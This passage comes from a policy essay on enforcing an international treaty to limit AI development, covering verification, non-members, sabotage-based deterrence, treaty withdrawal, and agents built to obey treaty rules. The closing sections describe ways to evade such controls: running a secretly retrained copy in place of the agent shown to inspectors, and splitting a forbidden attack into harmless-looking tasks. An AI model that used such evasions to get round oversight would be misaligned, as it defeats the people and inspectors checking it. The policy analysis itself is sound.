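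A speed limit on AI could be enforced like a trade deal. If China broke a 60-day waiting period, the United States could suspend its own until China complied. But this would speed up the race again, which would hurt the United States too. The penalty would also come too late if the breach had already given China a decisive advantage.

The 2025 draft agreement lets any member raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the agreement's council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

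However, the council acts only by consensus. The United States and China would both have seats, so each could block a finding against itself, and the agreed penalties would mainly threaten other countries. Majority voting would remove this veto, but then neither country would be likely to ratify. In practice, the penalty for a violation by either one would be whatever the other did in response.

A clear rule can help the side that complains of a breach, even without a judge to decide the case. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists cheating, including the Soviet violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, among the signs of arms control's decline. That treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. Moscow denied the breach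 for years, but the United States made the radar an obstacle to further arms treaties. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. A ban on training above a fixed number of FLOP would make a similar complaint possible, whereas a promise to develop AI "responsibly" would be too vague.

### Countries that stay outside

Because a treaty does not bind non-parties, its members have to make joining attractive or staying out expensive. The Montreal Protocol did both. From 1990 its members stopped importing the ozone-depleting gases it controls from non-parties. That year they also agreed on a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined within two years. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol.

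The AI equivalent of the import ban would be a ban on chip sales. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, only members may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. This would put strong pressure on any country that has to import its chips. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which could hardly sign the treaty because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan isn't a member of the NPT either, yet it accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

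Members could also share the benefits of AI, for example by giving newcomers computing power for permitted uses. The NPT made a similar offer of peaceful nuclear technology. Such a promise would be especially important to countries that feared a treaty would keep them behind for good.

If a country outside the 2025 draft agreement started work on superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "protective actions", which range from hacking the project to seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. That member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change the government. Members could take the same measures against a member that broke the agreement.

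Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence, an argument that many international lawyers would reject. A treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined it, and the UN Charter, which restricts the use of force, overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad and claimed self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

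The clause would still be useful among the members, because they promise not to treat a justified protective action as a provocation. China, for example, would have agreed beforehand not to retaliate if the United States destroyed a data centre in a third country. Without that promise, a strike meant to stop one dangerous project could start a war between the two strongest powers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

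Some strategists think the threat of attack could restrain governments without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their account, if one country tries to gain control of the world through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project because its success would endanger them. They might start with spies or hackers who secretly spoil training runs, and end with missile strikes on data centres. Since each government expects this, none should make the attempt.

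Such deterrence needs no signatures, Senate vote or shared definition. It also gives the weaker side a way to hold back the leader, which an equal speed limit does not. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose making it more stable by clarifying how each side would escalate and by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weak point. A government knows when a nuclear weapon has hit it, and then retaliates. To stop superintelligence, it would have to attack first, relying on intelligence reports about software in another country's data centre. It might attack too early because it mistook a large commercial model for a bid for dominance, or not discover the project until it was too late. A government might also mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage and strike back.

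Sabotage may achieve little. The computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept expanding its programme. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

Deterrence and a treaty can work together. A government is less likely to cheat on a treaty if it expects sabotage in response, and the treaty can specify which training runs would provoke sabotage. Inspectors could also reassure a rival that a suspicious building was harmless before anyone attacked it. Deterrence alone provides no such inspections, so every large data centre could cause alarm.

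### How states leave

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the withdrawal with one day left. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the next day, since it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, but they did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

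The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and after five years of fruitless complaints it withdrew in August 2019. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build hundreds of the missiles the treaty banned. An AI treaty could also fail because a member's breach goes unresolved or because a country outside it grows stronger.

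New START ended more gradually. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two presidents had used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Russia's promise to keep to the limits had outlasted the inspections by several years, which suggests that Russia kept it because more warheads were of little use, and not only because the treaty was binding.

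The United States can leave a treaty far more easily than it can join one. In December 1978, President Jimmy Carter gave notice that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, without asking the Senate. Several members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court threw out the case. George W. Bush left the missile defence treaty in the same way in 2002, and Donald Trump left the INF Treaty. Congress has tried to make an exception for NATO with a December 2023 law that forbids the president to leave without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could put the same rule in the law implementing an AI treaty, though a president might challenge it as unconstitutional.

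The 2025 draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, twice as long as the INF Treaty did. Amodei thinks American companies lead Chinese ones by no more than that, so a rival would have time to react. During those months, the departing country would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or destroy them, and afterwards members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China give up millions of chips.

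Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches inside each country's data centres that would let the other country permanently disable them. These would make leaving the treaty much less attractive. But a hacker who gained control of the switches could shut down the AI that hospitals and banks depend on. In a crisis over Taiwan, each government would also be tempted to use the switches first.

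### AI agents that obey treaties

Another proposal would build a treaty's rules into AI agents. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes agents that follow a government's instructions unless they would violate a particular treaty. If the United States and China had banned AI attacks on power grids by treaty, an American officer could not get such an agent to black out Shanghai. Developers already do something similar when they train models to follow a written set of principles. Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war.

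The paper's proposal is meant to allow AI agreements that would otherwise require unacceptable monitoring. Each side could check how the other's agents were built instead of watching everything they did. The agents would interpret the treaty under the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules, or under special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes. Their actions would legally count as those of the state that used them, so a government could not blame a breach on its software.

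The hardest part is making sure the other side uses the agents it has shown to inspectors. A government could demonstrate an obedient agent and secretly run a copy with the restriction trained out, so the plan would still need some control over what runs on the other country's chips. An operator could also divide a forbidden attack into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different agent. Generals would probably want an override in case an agent misread the treaty and refused a lawful order in wartime, but an override would also let them break the treaty.

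The proposal covers agents that states use and leaves those of private companies for later. This is a serious gap for limits on AI development, because private companies do most of the frontier work. If governments could close it, agents that refused to help with forbidden training would make a secret project harder to staff, since it would need more human researchers, any of whom might reveal it.
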